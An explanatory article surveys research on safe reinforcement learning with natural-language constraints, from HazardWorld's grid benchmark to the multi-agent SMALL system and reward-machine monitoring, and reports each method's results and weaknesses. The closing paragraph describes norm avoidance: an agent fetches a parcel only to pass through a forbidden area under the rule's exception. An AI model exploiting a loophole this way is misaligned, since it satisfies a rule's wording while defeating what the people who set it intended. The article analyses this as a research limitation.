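Most people can write a prohibition such as "don't walk on the grass", though few can write temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HazardWorld to test whether an agent can learn from such sentences. Its grid version measures 13 by 13 cells, including the walls, and the agent sees only the seven-by-seven area around it. The agent collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points respectively. The grid also contains lava, water and grass, and the text determines which of them to avoid.

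Online workers wrote 984 constraints for the grid, of three kinds:

- Budgetary constraints limit the number of visits, such as walking on lava at most five times.
- Relational constraints set a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps from water.
- Sequential constraints depend on the past, such as not walking on water after walking on grass.

A neural network called the constraint interpreter takes the text and the agent's view of the grid as input. It produces a mask that marks each visible cell 1 if the cell contains something the constraint is about and 0 otherwise. It also predicts how many violations the text allows. A second network uses the mask, this number and the view to choose the agent's moves.

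Given "you may cross X twice", the interpreter should mark X and predict a limit of 2. Given "don't enter X after visiting (1,2)", it should mark X only after the agent has visited (1,2). The interpreter has a memory of earlier states for rules of this kind.

Yang and colleagues trained the agent with 787 of the constraints and tested it with the other 197, on new maps. In the test, the key subtracted 3 points instead of adding 3, and the agent received no penalties for violations. It therefore had to apply its understanding of the text to a new task. Across the grid and a robot version, it earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing methods and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. They still considered the benchmark far from solved, especially where the constraints were complex or required planning.

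This approach still needs a designer to calculate the true cost of each violation during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) instead uses language models to predict the costs from the text. On the HazardWorld grid, the agent learned a safer policy from the predicted costs. However, the models sometimes misclassified risky but permitted moves as violations, which made the agent too cautious.

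Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, extended the idea to several agents at once. Their system, SMALL, has five steps:

1. A language model condenses the constraint into one clear sentence.
2. A program describes each agent's surroundings in words.
3. A second model converts both texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are in meaning.
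4. A small language model decides whether the agent is violating the constraint.
5. If it is, the predicted cost is a score based on the similarity. If not, the cost is 0.

The agents then learn with a Lagrange multiplier, as under an ordinary cost limit. In the grid task, two agents each look for a ball while avoiding each other and whichever hazards the text prohibits. A ball is worth up to 3 points, and its value falls over time. In the grid, robot and driving tasks, the agents earned about as much reward as strong existing methods, with significantly fewer violations. Wang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety.

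SMALL bases its costs on similarity, which measures how relevant a situation is to the rule, not how serious the violation is. It could therefore assign a higher cost to a minor violation in a situation that closely matches the rule's wording than to a serious one in a situation described differently. It assigns no cost to a violation that the small language model misses.

*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to extract the things to avoid from a sentence, such as plants that a robot must not bump into, and turn them into a list of simple logical statements. A reward machine, an automaton similar to the one in a restraining bolt, then monitors the agent and penalises violations, so the language model does not have to judge each step. A person could check the list before training starts, which is much harder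 to do with a similarity score.

Interpreting the sentence correctly does not prevent norm avoidance. If the rule is "stay out of X unless you are carrying a parcel", an accurate model will predict no violation when an agent fetches a parcel just to get through. A human listener might guess that the exception is for deliveries, but these systems check only whether the agent's behaviour breaks the rule, not why it is carrying the parcel.
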